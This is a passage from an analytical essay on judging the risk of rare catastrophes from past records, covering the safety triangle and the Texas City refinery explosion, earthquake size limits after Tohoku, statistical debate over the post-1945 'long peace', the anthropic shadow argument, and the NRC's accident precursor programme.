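Workplace safety has a much older tradition of treating minor accidents as a guide to the worst ones, whereas dragon kings imply that moderate accidents reveal too little about them. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, reported 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents with no injury for every major injury. This ratio became known as the safety triangle, and later versions put deaths at the top. The triangle implied that a company could prevent deaths by reducing minor accidents, which are frequent enough to count. Heinrich never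 shared the data behind his ratios, according to a history of safety science by TU Delft, a Dutch university.

One claim is that accidents become rarer as they become more severe, a pattern that also holds for nearly everything in the preceding sections, including wars. The promise to managers depends on a separate claim, that minor and severe accidents have the same causes.

Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, tested the triangle at individual workplaces, using 13 years of records from more than 25,000 American mines. They found that less severe incidents at a mine raised the probability of a death there in later years, and that the effect generally shrank as the incidents became milder. This gives a rough triangle, whose shape depended on how they divided the incidents by severity. *Heinrich Revisited* (2020), a follow-up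 on mining, also concludes that less severe incidents can predict deaths in a later year, with significant caveats.

The study is good evidence that mines with many injuries are more dangerous than mines with few. It does not support a fixed ratio of injuries to deaths, which is a much stronger claim than a raised probability of death. It also measured only whether a mine had a fatal accident, and most fatal accidents kill one person, so it provides little evidence about explosions that kill dozens.

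The ratio between injuries and deaths has not held over time. The rate of recordable injuries in the United States fell from 8.5 per 200,000 working hours in 1993 to 3.0 in 2016, according to EHS Today's *New Campbell Institute Report Reinvents Safety Triangle*. Deaths at work fell only from 6,331 to 5,190 over the same period, and the 2016 total was the highest in eight years. If the death rate had fallen as fast as the injury rate, there would have been fewer than 3,000 deaths in 2016, even with the larger workforce.

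The likely reason is that most minor injuries could never have killed anyone. Researchers published by the American Society of Safety Professionals read 571 injury descriptions from several companies. The injuries did form a triangle, but only a small share of the minor ones could have been serious or fatal. A former global safety director at General Motors gives a similar account in Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*. In the late 1980s, he and his colleagues noticed that the hazards that killed workers had nothing to do with sprains and strains, but senior managers were hard to persuade because they believed in the triangle.

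### The Texas City refinery

On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. Workers were restarting a unit that helps make high-octane petrol. They pumped flammable liquid into a 52-metre tower for over three hours without removing any, while a faulty instrument showed the level falling. Liquid filled the pipe at the top, relief valves opened, and the overflow shot out of a stack that had no flare to burn it off. An idling truck probably ignited the vapour. Everyone who died was in or near temporary offices that BP had placed as close as 37 metres to the equipment.

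The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board's final report, published in 2007, found that the refinery had told BP's head of refining in July 2004 that its rate of recordable injuries was the "best ever". BP calculated this rate as the number of recordable injuries per 100 full-time workers, and counted a death the same as any other recordable injury. Six days before the explosion, the refinery's manager told supervisors that safety performance in 2005 might be the best ever too.

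| Indicator at Texas City | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Recordable injury rate, mid-2004 | "Best ever" |
| Leaks and other losses of containment per year | Up from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004 |
| Actions completed after process safety investigations, end of 2004 | 33% |
| Deaths in 2004 | 3, in two accidents |
| Damage from a furnace pipe fire, March 2004 | $30 million |

BP also commissioned a review chaired by James Baker, the former US secretary of state. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) distinguished personal safety, which concerns slips, falls and vehicle accidents that usually hurt one worker, from process safety, which concerns leaks, fires and explosions. It concluded that BP had "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates" as a sign that process safety was acceptable. The panel added that BP was not alone in relying on injury rates. According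 to the CSB, executives had considered further intervention at Texas City but held back because injury rates were improving.

The process safety indicators were worse, but hindsight makes them look clearer than they were. Investigators studied a refinery that had exploded, and the predictive value of its 607 leaks depends on how many refineries with as many leaks did not explode. A rising count can also reflect better reporting. The most specific warning was a set of eight serious incidents in which flammable material had escaped from the same stack. BP's databases had no record of three of them. In the five years before the disaster, the liquid in the tower had risen above the range of its level gauge in more than three-quarters of startups.

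### When small accidents predict large ones

Small accidents help to predict large ones when both have the same causes and the same controls prevent them. At Texas City, earlier startups of the overfilled tower followed the same path as the fatal one and differed only in how much liquid escaped, whether it caught fire and who was nearby. Sprained ankles did not help to predict that accident, because handrails and training in lifting prevent sprains but do not keep liquid inside a tower. In a mine, the same badly supported roof can bruise one worker and kill another, which may be why the triangle holds up better there.

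The relationship between injury rates and fatal accidents can also break down once managers rely on it. A company trying to reduce its injury rate is likely to start with the injuries that are easiest to prevent, or to discourage workers from reporting injuries. The rate then falls without any change in the hazards that kill. Incentives affected a better indicator at Texas City, the completion rate for process safety actions, which fell after BP removed it from the bonus formula in 2003.

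Even when small accidents have the same causes as large ones, they provide little evidence about controls that act late in an accident. A containment building matters only after a core has started to melt, so a thousand minor faults in pumps and valves would not show whether the building works. Classifying accidents by how far they progressed is more informative than classifying them by how much harm they did. Reactor regulators do this by scoring partial failures on the chance that each could have led to a meltdown.

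## Long records of earthquakes and wars, and what quiet periods show

Nuclear accident records cover about 70 years. Records of earthquakes and wars go back much further, and researchers have long argued over what they show about the worst case and what a long period without a disaster shows.

### The Gutenberg–Richter law

Seismologists measure an earthquake by its seismic moment, which is the stiffness of the rock multiplied by the area of fault that slipped and the distance it slipped. Magnitude is a logarithmic scale of moment, and each step up means about 32 times as much moment. In the 1940s Beno Gutenberg and Charles Richter found that earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each step up in magnitude, a pattern called the Gutenberg–Richter law. These two facts imply that seismic moment follows a power law with a tail index of about two-thirds.

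Because this index is below 1, the law would imply an infinite amount of movement in the Earth's crust if it extended to ever larger earthquakes, so the curve has to bend downwards somewhere. Estimating the worst earthquake that could hit a coast means estimating where the curve bends.

### The Tohoku earthquake

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.1 earthquake struck off the north-east coast of Honshu, Japan. The earthquake and its tsunami killed nearly 20,000 people, did more than $300 billion of damage and caused the Fukushima nuclear disaster. Japan's official hazard map had assumed a maximum magnitude of about 7.7 for the area. The earthquake had more than 100 times the seismic moment of a magnitude 7.7 earthquake.

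*Tohoku earthquake* (Kagan and Jackson, 2011) attributes the underestimate to guessing the maximum magnitude from the local history of earthquakes. Many seismologists divided faults into segments and assumed that each segment produced its own characteristic earthquake, limited in size by the segment's length or past earthquakes. Most other published estimates of the maximum magnitude for the area were between 7 and 8.5. The engineers who treated the worst flood on record as the worst possible flood made a similar mistake.

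The official figure was inconsistent even with the local data. Kagan and Jackson fitted a power law that bends at a "corner magnitude" to earthquakes from 1977 to 2010 in the zone that runs from Japan to Kamchatka in Russia. Their best estimate of the corner was 8.7. The 95% range started at about 8.2 and had no upper limit, because 34 years of data from one zone were too few to locate the bend.

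Tohoku lies on a subduction zone, where one tectonic plate slides under another. Kagan and Jackson compared 18 such zones and found that their tail indices and corner magnitudes did not differ significantly, so earthquakes in one zone were evidence about the others. Pooling data from all subduction zones raised the lower limit on the corner magnitude to 9.0. A single zone might go centuries without a magnitude 9 earthquake, but five zones had had one in about 110 years, including the Japan–Kamchatka zone in 1952.

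The upper limit on earthquake size came from physics. Satellites and geological evidence show how fast the plates move, and earthquakes must account for most of that movement in the long run. If the moderate earthquakes in a zone account for only part of it, larger ones must account for the rest. The method is sensitive to its inputs. With a tail index of two-thirds, the total moment grows as the cube root of the largest earthquake's moment, so doubling the estimated total makes the largest earthquake's moment eight times bigger and its magnitude 0.6 higher. One input, the width of the part of the fault that sticks and slips, is uncertain by a factor of three. Kagan and Jackson estimated a corner magnitude between 9.0 and 9.7 for subduction zones.

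That range appeared in print after the earthquake, which weakens it as a prediction. The companion paper, *Long- and Short-Term Earthquake Forecasts during the Tohoku Sequence* (2012), lists earlier published estimates of the maximum magnitude. Worldwide statistics gave about 8.3, plate movement gave 8.5 to 8.7 with a margin of 0.3, and a 2004 study that combined both gave 9.6. Only the last comfortably allowed for Tohoku, but all were well above the official 7.7.

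The 2004 estimates also fit the observed frequency of the largest earthquakes. They imply 5.2 earthquakes of magnitude 9 or more per century worldwide, and five occurred in the last hundred years. Kagan and Jackson call the close match a coincidence, since a count this small could easily have been three or eight. Still, the calculation extrapolates from about 77 earthquakes a year above magnitude 5.7 to events with some 90,000 times the moment. Earthquake records can support an extrapolation that long because seismologists have thousands of them, the same process produces small and large earthquakes, and plate motion provides an independent measure of the total moment. A hundred losses above $1 million could not support one, and cyber losses have no known total that they must add up to.

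Extrapolation has limits even for earthquakes. Kagan and Jackson estimate that the average interval between magnitude 10 earthquakes worldwide is about 475 years using one formula for the bend and 1,750 years using another.

### The long peace

Wars have no equivalent of plate movement, so estimates of their risk depend entirely on the historical record. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist, proposed in the 1940s that wars between states break out at random at a constant rate, and that their sizes follow a power law that does not change over time. The historian John Lewis Gaddis later called the decades after the Second World War the "long peace", because the great powers had not fought one another directly on anything like the earlier scale. If Richardson was right, this peace could have occurred by chance, without any fall in the underlying risk of war.

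Clauset tested Richardson's model on the 95 interstate wars from 1823 to 2003, whose battle deaths have a tail index of 0.53. A new war began every 1.9 years on average, and he could not reject the model based on either the gaps between wars or their sizes. Large wars, the quarter with at least 26,625 battle deaths, began every 6.2 years on average from 1823 to 1939. Only five began from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years.

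To find out whether this drop was unusual, Clauset simulated many alternative histories. Each one kept the real starting dates but gave every war a size drawn at random from the 95 recorded sizes, so the chance that a war was large stayed the same after 1945. In 62% of them, some period of 64 years or more had five or fewer large wars. A period like the long peace is therefore quite ordinary even if the process that produces wars doesn't change.

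The 62% is the chance that such a quiet period occurs at some point in 181 years. Simple calculations from Clauset's counts give a lower chance for a period fixed in advance.

| Question, assuming the process did not change | Chance |
|---|---|
| Would any 64-year period have five or fewer large wars? | 62% |
| Would one particular 64-year period, at the average rate for 1823–2003? | about 15% |
| Would one particular 64-year period, at the average rate for 1823–1939? | about 5% |

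The first row is the fairer test if people noticed the long peace only because it was quiet. The others are fairer if there were good reasons to expect a change in 1945 whatever happened next, and the invention of nuclear weapons is one. The last row is close to the usual threshold for statistical significance, but it treats the rate before 1940 as exactly known when that rate is estimated from only 19 wars.

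Clauset also estimated how long the peace would have to last to be convincing. If large wars continued at one every 12.8 years, the pattern would take about another 100 years after 2003 to fall outside 95% of the simulated histories. With no large wars at all, it would take only a few decades less. The unchanged model gives a 43% chance per century of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War.

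This evidence does not show that the peace since 1945 is an accident. Clauset concludes that any change since then cannot have been dramatic, which seems too strong. The rate of large wars in the record halved, but this was not statistically distinguishable from chance, so the test could easily have missed a real halving.

### Studies that find a change

Clauset first published this result in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018), and several groups have since reached different conclusions.

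| Study | Wars | What it compares | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clauset | 95 between states, 1823–2003 | Number of large wars over time | No detectable change |
| Nygård and colleagues | 95 between states | All battle deaths, small wars included | Change most likely in 1950 |
| van Weezel | 570, including civil wars, 1816–2007 | Share of wars above each size | Likely decline from 1947, but only relative to world population |
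| Spagat and colleagues | 252 conventional wars, 1800–2011 | Number of wars above each size | Fewer after 1950, unclear for the largest quarter |

Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, used the same data source as Clauset. They modelled the whole distribution of battle deaths, which gives the test more events but also means that a change among small and medium wars can produce the result even if the tail stayed the same. The date of the change is also uncertain. Hjort and Cunen had earlier analysed only the 51 largest wars and found the clearest break in 1965, as described in PRIO's *The Long Peace Most Likely Began during the Vietnam War*. Hjort told Apollon, the University of Oslo's research magazine, that the break could have come in 1945, during the Korean War or at the end of the Vietnam War, but that the difference between before and after was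 clear.

Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel object in *After the Hemoclysm* that Clauset's data leave out many wars before 1914, because a war counted only if Britain or France recognised both sides as states. The data contain no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913, although European armies were conquering much of both regions. They also exclude the American, Russian, Spanish and Chinese civil wars. These omissions make the nineteenth century look too peaceful and so hide a later decline.

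Spagat and colleagues used a newer database that includes any conventional war with at least 500 battlefield deaths, whoever fought it. It lists 203 wars from 1800 to 1950, or 1.34 a year. At that rate, 82 wars would be expected to begin between 1951 and 2011, but only 49 did. If the rate had stayed the same, the chance of so few would be below 1 in 10,000. For wars above the median size of about 4,200 deaths, the chance of seeing as few as occurred is about 3%. They found no good evidence of a slowdown among the largest quarter of wars, but note that their method would probably miss one in a group this small.

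Their count of very large wars is consistent with Clauset's result. Ten wars that began from 1800 to 1950 killed more than 100,000 soldiers. That rate implies four more between 1951 and 2011, and four occurred. Four expected wars are too few to prove that nothing changed, but the count gives no sign that the tail has become thinner.

The remaining disagreement is about whether to adjust war deaths for world population. Van Weezel (2020), in *Decline of war or end of positive check?*, found no convincing decline in battle deaths themselves, but a likely one after dividing them by world population. Clauset argues that this division creates a trend by itself, because it assumes that a larger population in Canada would make a war in Yemen deadlier. Spagat and colleagues reply that the adjusted figure is useful in the same way as a homicide rate. Both are right about different questions, since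 the adjusted figure measures the danger to an average person, while the unadjusted one is needed to estimate how many people the next great war could kill.

Overall, there is good evidence that wars have become less frequent, but weak evidence that the worst possible war has become less likely.

### How much a run without disaster shows

The same problem arises with any disaster that has not yet happened. If disasters strike at random at a constant rate of r per year, the chance of none in n years is e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. A record of n quiet years therefore rules out rates above about 3/n per year at 95% confidence, but any lower rate, including zero, remains consistent with the record.

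| Years without a disaster | Highest rate the record allows | Chance of a disaster in the next ten years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 a year, or one every 3.3 years | 95% |
| 50 | 0.06 a year, or one every 17 years | 45% |
| 300 | 0.01 a year, or one every 100 years | 10% |

So ten quiet years are compatible with an almost certain disaster in the next ten. Much lower rates fit the record even better, so the bound is not a forecast. Someone who started by treating every annual probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely would put the chance of a disaster next year at 1 in 12 after ten quiet years and 1 in 52 after 50. But that starting assumption is arbitrary, and with so little data it strongly affects the answer.

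Kagan and Jackson applied the same bound to Tohoku. On one reading of the historical evidence, no magnitude 9 earthquake struck the area between 869 and 2011, a gap of 1,142 years. An average interval of 382 years would give a 5% chance of a gap at least that long. They had estimated an average of 300 to 400 years from moderate earthquakes and plate movement. At 300 years the chance is only 2%, so the gap fits the top of their range better. They consider the gap compatible with their estimate, partly because an earthquake in 1611 may have been as large as the one in 2011, in which case the 1,142-year gap is an artefact of the records.

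The bound limits only how often disasters occur. Suppose that 50 years have passed without a disaster of a given size, and that such disasters occur at the highest rate the record allows, one every 17 years. With a tail index of 0.53, as for wars, disasters at least ten times that size could still come every 56 years. With an index of 1.5, they would come about every 530 years. A quiet record is therefore less reassuring about the very worst events when the tail is heavier.

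### When exposure or technology changes

The formula 3/n also assumes that each year of the record was as dangerous as next year will be. If the number of people or systems at risk is growing, most of the quiet years had only a fraction of the current exposure. Counting units of exposure, such as system-years, instead of calendar years corrects for this growth.

Suppose that the number of systems doubles every year, starting from one, and that none causes a disaster in ten years. The total exposure is 1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 512 = 1,023 system-years, so the upper bound is 3/1,023 disasters per system-year. Next year there will be 1,024 systems, so the upper bound on expected disasters that year is about three. The ten quiet years therefore give no more reassurance about the next year than one quiet year would if the number of systems stayed constant.

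| Annual growth in exposure | Highest rate for next year after 10 quiet years | Highest rate for next year after 50 quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| 10% | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| 30% | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| 100% | 3.0 | 3.0 |

When exposure grows fast, the length of the record hardly matters, because nearly all the exposure is recent. Even at 10% growth a year, 50 quiet years count for about as much as ten years at today's level of exposure.

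A change in technology can make the old part of a record irrelevant. Wars before 1945 provide no direct evidence about how often nuclear powers will fight a nuclear war. The relevant record starts in 1949, when the Soviet Union became the second country to test a nuclear weapon. The 77 years since then are consistent with a rate of up to 3.9% a year, or one nuclear war every 26 years. If each new system has better safeguards than the last, this upper bound is too high, but the case for a lower one depends on evidence about the safeguards.

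The rate can also depend on how long the quiet has lasted. In *Testing the Power-Law Hypothesis of the Inter-Conflict Interval*, Okamoto, Yoshimoto and colleagues (2023) found that the gaps between interstate conflicts from 1816 to 2014 follow a power law, and they model each pair of countries as a separate series of gaps. Under this model, a long peace is stronger evidence of continued peace than it would be at a constant rate. If the tail index is 1, two countries that have been at peace for 50 years have a 50% chance of at least 50 more, while two that have been at peace for five years have the same chance of at least five more. This need not contradict Clauset's constant worldwide rate, since many irregular series can look steady when combined.

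Kagan and Jackson found that large earthquakes cluster, and that one of magnitude 7.5 or more often follows another in practically the same place. This is evidence against some seismologists' view that a large earthquake relieves strain, making its own area safer and long-quiet areas more dangerous.

### Catastrophes that leave no observers

Some disasters might be missing from a record because nobody would have survived to write it. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued that people therefore systematically underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that could destroy humanity, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcano eruptions. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) set out a simple model of the effect. It mentions the eruption of Toba in Sumatra 74,000 years ago, which according to one speculative hypothesis left only about 1,000 people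 alive.

Ćirković and colleagues give an example in which an eruption has a 50% chance of happening in each period and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Each period therefore has a 50% chance of no eruption, a 5% chance of an eruption that humanity survives and a 45% chance of extinction. Survivors will typically find eruptions in 5 of every 55 past periods, or 9%, when the true rate is 5.5 times higher. If eruptions were always fatal, survivors would find none, however frequent they were. The researchers concluded that historical estimates of how often such events happen deserve no confidence when the events are certain to cause extinction.

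In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) made a similar argument about events that could destroy the whole planet. They reasoned that if intelligent life takes more than four billion years to evolve, any observer will find that their planet has survived that long, even if most planets do not. To avoid this problem, they looked for evidence in when habitable planets form. If such catastrophes were frequent, observers should mostly find themselves on planets that formed early.

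*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) argues that the selection effect makes no difference to the estimate, because survival is evidence that eruptions are rare and this cancels the bias. As an example, take a history of 22 periods with two eruptions, both survived, again with a 10% chance of surviving each one. We can compare a true rate of 1 in 2 with a true rate of 1 in 11, the rate in the record.

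| Evidence | Rate it favours | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity survived all 22 periods | 1 in 11 | about 79,000 to 1 |
| Given survival, only two eruptions occurred | 1 in 2 | about 15 to 1 |
| Both together | 1 in 11 | about 5,200 to 1 |

The argument for an anthropic shadow uses only the second row. The combined figure is the same as for a coin that lands heads twice in 22 flips, where nobody would suspect a selection effect.

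Thomas also imagines an observer on Mars who studies the same geological record and would exist whatever happened on Earth. She has no reason to correct for selection and would estimate a rate close to the one observed. A person on Earth has the same evidence, except that he also knows he is the one on Earth, a fact that does not depend on how often volcanoes erupt.

Selecting only survivors distorts a record. If a researcher studies only centenarians on a Mediterranean diet, none of them will have died young of a heart attack, but this shows nothing about the diet. If the researcher had instead chosen young people on the diet at random and they had all lived to 100, that would be strong evidence for the diet. Thomas thinks humanity's history differs from the first case because nobody chose Earth for having survived.

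The disagreement is about what people should conclude from their own existence. Worlds with frequent fatal eruptions contain fewer people, and on some theories this affects which world one is probably in. Thomas holds that ordinary reasoning about chance should not depend on such theories, because otherwise our estimate of a coin's bias would depend on how many people exist as a result of the flip. *A Pin and a Balloon* defends the anthropic shadow, suggesting that Earth's climate may have stayed habitable by luck and may therefore be more fragile than its history implies. The comparison with Mars is a strong reason to side with Thomas, because a defender of the anthropic shadow has to explain why two people who know the same facts about volcanoes should expect different numbers of eruptions.

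If Thomas is right, the ordinary bound applies to extinction as well. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years, which limits the rate of extinction from natural causes to about 1 in 67,000 per year. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) estimated this risk from the same period, and Thomas argues that their corrections for observer selection were unnecessary. Their estimate leaves out risks that people create, such as nuclear weapons, which have existed for only about 80 of those years.

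## Precursor analysis at nuclear power plants

A bound based on years without a disaster counts a year with a near-disaster the same as an uneventful one. Near-disasters are more common than disasters, so an analyst who can estimate how close each one came has much more data. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has made such estimates for American power reactors since 1979, in its Accident Sequence Precursor programme. A precursor is an event that completes some of the steps that lead to a disaster, which in this programme means core damage, where the reactor's fuel overheats and can melt.

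### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

On 24 September 1977 a false signal at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio closed a valve that supplied water to a steam generator, which removes heat from the reactor. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), a relief valve on the reactor's cooling system then opened nine times and stuck open. Cooling water escaped, but the operators judged from their instruments that the system was filling up and switched off the emergency pumps. After about 20 minutes they noticed the open valve and blocked the leak. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and the fuel was not damaged.

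Bert Dunn, an engineer at the reactor's designer, Babcock & Wilcox, warned colleagues in February 1978 that making the same mistake of cutting back emergency water at full power could leave the core without enough water. The company had not passed his warning on to plant operators by 28 March 1979, when a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, another Babcock & Wilcox plant. Standard readings again suggested that the system was overfilling, according to the EPRI Journal (1980), a magazine of the electric power industry's research institute. The operators cut back the emergency water and took more than two hours to block the leak, and about half the core melted.

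The NRC puts the chance that the Davis-Besse event would have ended in core damage at 1 in 1,000, the minimum for its list of the most serious precursors. Two other events of the 1970s score at least 300 times higher, so the score gave little sign that the Davis-Besse event would be the one to recur. The useful warning was in the details of the event, which showed the mistake that trained operators would make when the valve stuck.

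The idea of analysing precursors predates the accident at Three Mile Island. In 1975 a government-sponsored study, WASH-1400, calculated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). A committee that reviewed the study in 1978 recommended applying its methods to real events that looked like the start of a serious accident. After Three Mile Island, an official inquiry called for operating experience to be evaluated systematically across the industry, and the NRC set up its precursor programme in response.

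### How the programme scores an event

Plant operators must report certain problems to the NRC, such as the failure of a safety system. Idaho National Laboratory checks each report against criteria that include a loss of outside power, a leak of reactor coolant and the failure of emergency equipment. Reviewers can also keep any event that, in their experience, could have led to core damage. This screening eliminates about 85% of reports. NRC analysts dismiss some of the rest with simple calculations based on pessimistic assumptions. For the others, they adapt a computer model of the plant to match what happened.

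The model is a probabilistic safety assessment that consists largely of event trees. Each tree starts with an initiating event, which disturbs the reactor and makes it depend on its safety systems, and then branches at each system according to whether that system works.

Suppose a simplified plant loses its outside power. It has two diesel generators, each with a 3% chance of failing, and a steam-driven pump that needs neither of them and has a 5% chance of failing. If all three fail, the crew has a 10% chance of failing to restore power before the fuel overheats. If the failures are independent, the chance of core damage is 0.03 × 0.03 × 0.05 × 0.1, or 4.5 in a million. This is the conditional core damage probability, the chance of core damage given the initiating event, which here is the loss of outside power.

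Analysts treat equipment that failed in the real event as certain to fail, and assume that equipment that worked had its usual chance of failing. If one generator was already broken when the power went out, the probability becomes 0.03 × 0.05 × 0.1, or 150 in a million. The score is 33 times higher even if the other generator started immediately.

Faults are often found when no initiating event has occurred. Analysts then calculate how much the fault increased the chance of core damage while it lasted. Suppose a test shows that one generator has been broken for 90 days at a plant that loses outside power three times a century on average. The chance of losing outside power during those 90 days was about 0.74%. The fault raised the chance of core damage after a power loss from 4.5 to 150 in a million, so the increase in core damage probability is 0.74% of that difference, or 1.1 in a million.

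Overlapping faults are much more dangerous than a single fault. If the steam-driven pump had also been broken for 30 of the 90 days, a power loss during those 30 days would have had a 3 in 1,000 chance of causing core damage. Those 30 days alone would add about 7 in a million to the probability of core damage, nearly seven times as much as 90 days without the generator. The precursor programme looks for these overlaps because the NRC's ordinary inspection process assesses each deficiency separately. But plants do not usually have to report the failure of one of several similar pumps or generators, so analysts also have to search inspection records.

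The programme's web page, the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, gives three cut-offs for both kinds of score.

| Conditional probability, or increase in probability | NRC's term |
|---|---|
| At least 1 in 1,000,000 | Precursor |
| At least 1 in 10,000 | Important precursor |
| At least 1 in 1,000 | Significant precursor, which the NRC reports to Congress |

The NRC sets the lowest cut-off higher for initiating events at some plants to exclude routine shutdowns. In March 2024 a transformer fire shut down the Waterford plant in Louisiana. The event scored 6 in a million, below that plant's cut-off of 18 in a million, so it did not count as a precursor. In July a loss of outside power at the South Texas plant scored 4 in a million and did count. A plant's number of precursors therefore depends partly on its cut-off.

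### From scores to an accident frequency

If 1,000 events each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in core damage, we would expect one accident on average. Adding the events' probabilities therefore gives an expected number of accidents, and dividing that by the number of reactor-years gives a frequency.

| Group | Precursors | Chance of core damage in each | Expected accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 60 | 3 in a million | 0.00018 |
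| Moderate | 12 | 20 in a million | 0.00024 |
| Severe | 2 | 400 in a million | 0.00080 |
| Total | 74 | | 0.00122 |

The estimated frequency is 0.00122 / 1,000, or about 1.2 accidents per million reactor-years. Without the precursors, 1,000 reactor-years with no accident would rule out only frequencies above about 3,000 per million reactor-years. The much lower estimate comes from combining the precursors with the plant model, so its accuracy depends on the accuracy of that model.

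The estimate also depends heavily on the two severe events, which account for 66% of the total. If severe events occur twice a decade on average, 14% of decades have none and 5% have at least five. The estimate would be 0.4 per million in a decade with none and 2.4 per million in a decade with five, even though the plants were equally safe in both.

### The results for 2015–2024

In the real record, too, a few events account for most of the risk. The *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) lists 165 plant reports for 2024. The first screening removed 141, and nine of the remaining 24 qualified as precursors. Inspectors found a tenth that no plant had reported. From 2015 to 2024 the programme identified 74 precursors, its lowest ten-year total. Only two were important precursors, both losses of outside power, and they account for about 65% of the total risk.

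These figures put limits on the frequency. Each of the two important precursors scored at least 1 in 10,000, and neither reached 1 in 1,000, so all 74 together amount to between 0.0003 and 0.003 expected accidents. The United States had 94 commercial reactors at the end of 2024 (Patel 2026, *Federal Court Upholds NRC’s Generic Severe-Accident Review for Nuclear Plant License Renewals*) and slightly more earlier in the decade. That gives about 950 reactor-years and a frequency between 1 in 3 million and 1 in 300,000 per reactor-year. Even the higher figure is below 1 in 100,000, the low end of engineers' estimates for most reactors.

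One likely reason is that precursor scores are heavy-tailed, so a typical decade's total is below the long-run average. Two of the 74 precursors scored at least 100 times the minimum, which would imply a tail index of about 0.8 if the scores followed a power law. The scores are probabilities, so they cannot exceed 1. If the power law held up to that limit, precursors above 1 in 1,000 would account for more than four-fifths of the expected accidents in the long run, yet about seven decades in ten would contain no precursor that severe. Under the same assumption, the estimated frequency would rise to about 1 in 170,000.

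That calculation is rough because the top group has only two events, so the index could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.2. The higher cut-offs at some plants also exclude mild events, which makes the tail look heavier.

Hunter found no statistically significant increase in precursors of any type and concluded that the NRC's oversight remains effective. The numbers are too small to support much confidence in that conclusion. If the true rate of important precursors had doubled from two to four per decade, there would still be about a one-in-four chance of seeing two or fewer in a decade. Diesel generators accounted for 16 precursors in the last three years, which equals the record set in 1990–1992 and may be a warning. These were not 16 independent failures, because in April 2024 a single failed part at the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania affected both reactors and counted as two precursors.

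The number of precursors identified also depends on reporting and inspection. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* put the number of plant reports to screen at 300–400 a year in its 2020 edition and 100–200 in its 2024 edition. About half of the decade's precursors came from inspection findings. *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has another nuclear meltdown* (Nilsen, 2026), a CNN article published in March 2026, describes an internal NRC proposal to cut inspection hours by 40%. If the NRC makes that cut, the number of precursors identified could later fall because inspectors are missing more of them, even if just as many occur.

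Data from a longer period give better evidence of improvement. The table below adds up the scores in the NRC's list of significant precursors. It omits Three Mile Island, as the NRC does, because the core was damaged.

| Period | Significant precursors | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1973–1979 | 33 | 0.96 |
| 1980–1989 | 12 | 0.044 |
| 1990–1999 | 3 | 0.011 |
| 2000–2009 | 1 | 0.006 |
| 2010 to mid-2024 | 0 | 0 |

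The sum fell by a factor of about 20 between the first two rows, even though the number of reactors grew. Two events account for nearly three-quarters of the 0.96. In March 1975, an engineer using a candle to look for air leaks at Browns Ferry in Alabama started a fire that disabled one reactor's entire emergency cooling system. This event scored 0.4. In March 1978, an instrument failure at Rancho Seco in California misled operators about the water in a steam generator, which boiled dry. This event scored 0.3. Without these two events, the sum would have fallen from 0.26 to 0.044, a factor of six.

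### The dispute over the 1970s

The programme's first major study, Minarick and Kukielka's *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (1982), was controversial because its estimate of the frequency of severe core damage was so high. An NRC summary gives the estimate as 1.7 to 4.5 per 1,000 reactor-years, about 34 to 90 times the WASH-1400 figure. The study covered 1969 to 1979. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, Minarick and Kukielka started from about 19,400 reports, examined 529 in detail and found 169 precursors, of which they considered 52 significant.

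The scores in the NRC's current list roughly reproduce the top of that range. The study gave Three Mile Island a score of 1, which raises the total for the 1970s to 1.96. US plants had run for roughly 430 reactor-years by then, so the total works out to about 4.5 per 1,000 reactor-years. Three Mile Island, Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco account for 87% of the total.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry founded after Three Mile Island, said the estimate was 30 times too high, according to a 1983 NRC letter. Dividing the estimate by 30 gives between 1 in 18,000 and 1 in 6,700 per reactor-year, close to the estimate in WASH-1400.

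Neither estimate fits the accident record well if the rate stayed constant. At the industry's rates, the chance of at least one core damage accident by the end of 1979 was between 2% and 6%, yet one occurred that year at Three Mile Island. US plants have since run for at least 4,000 reactor-years without another, although about seven would be expected at the study's lowest rate. The simplest explanation is that the risk fell. Plants changed their equipment, training and procedures after the accident, so a fair estimate for the 1970s would be too high for the 1990s.

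The study's estimate is still fragile. Without Three Mile Island, the total of 0.96 gives about 2.2 accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, and the scores of 0.4 and 0.3 account for most of that. At Browns Ferry the crew cooled the damaged reactor with pumps intended for other purposes, so the score depends on how likely another crew would have been to do the same, which equipment records don't show. If both scores were ten times too high, the estimate would fall to 0.8 per 1,000. That is still about five times the top of the industry's range, so an error in these two scores cannot explain the whole dispute.

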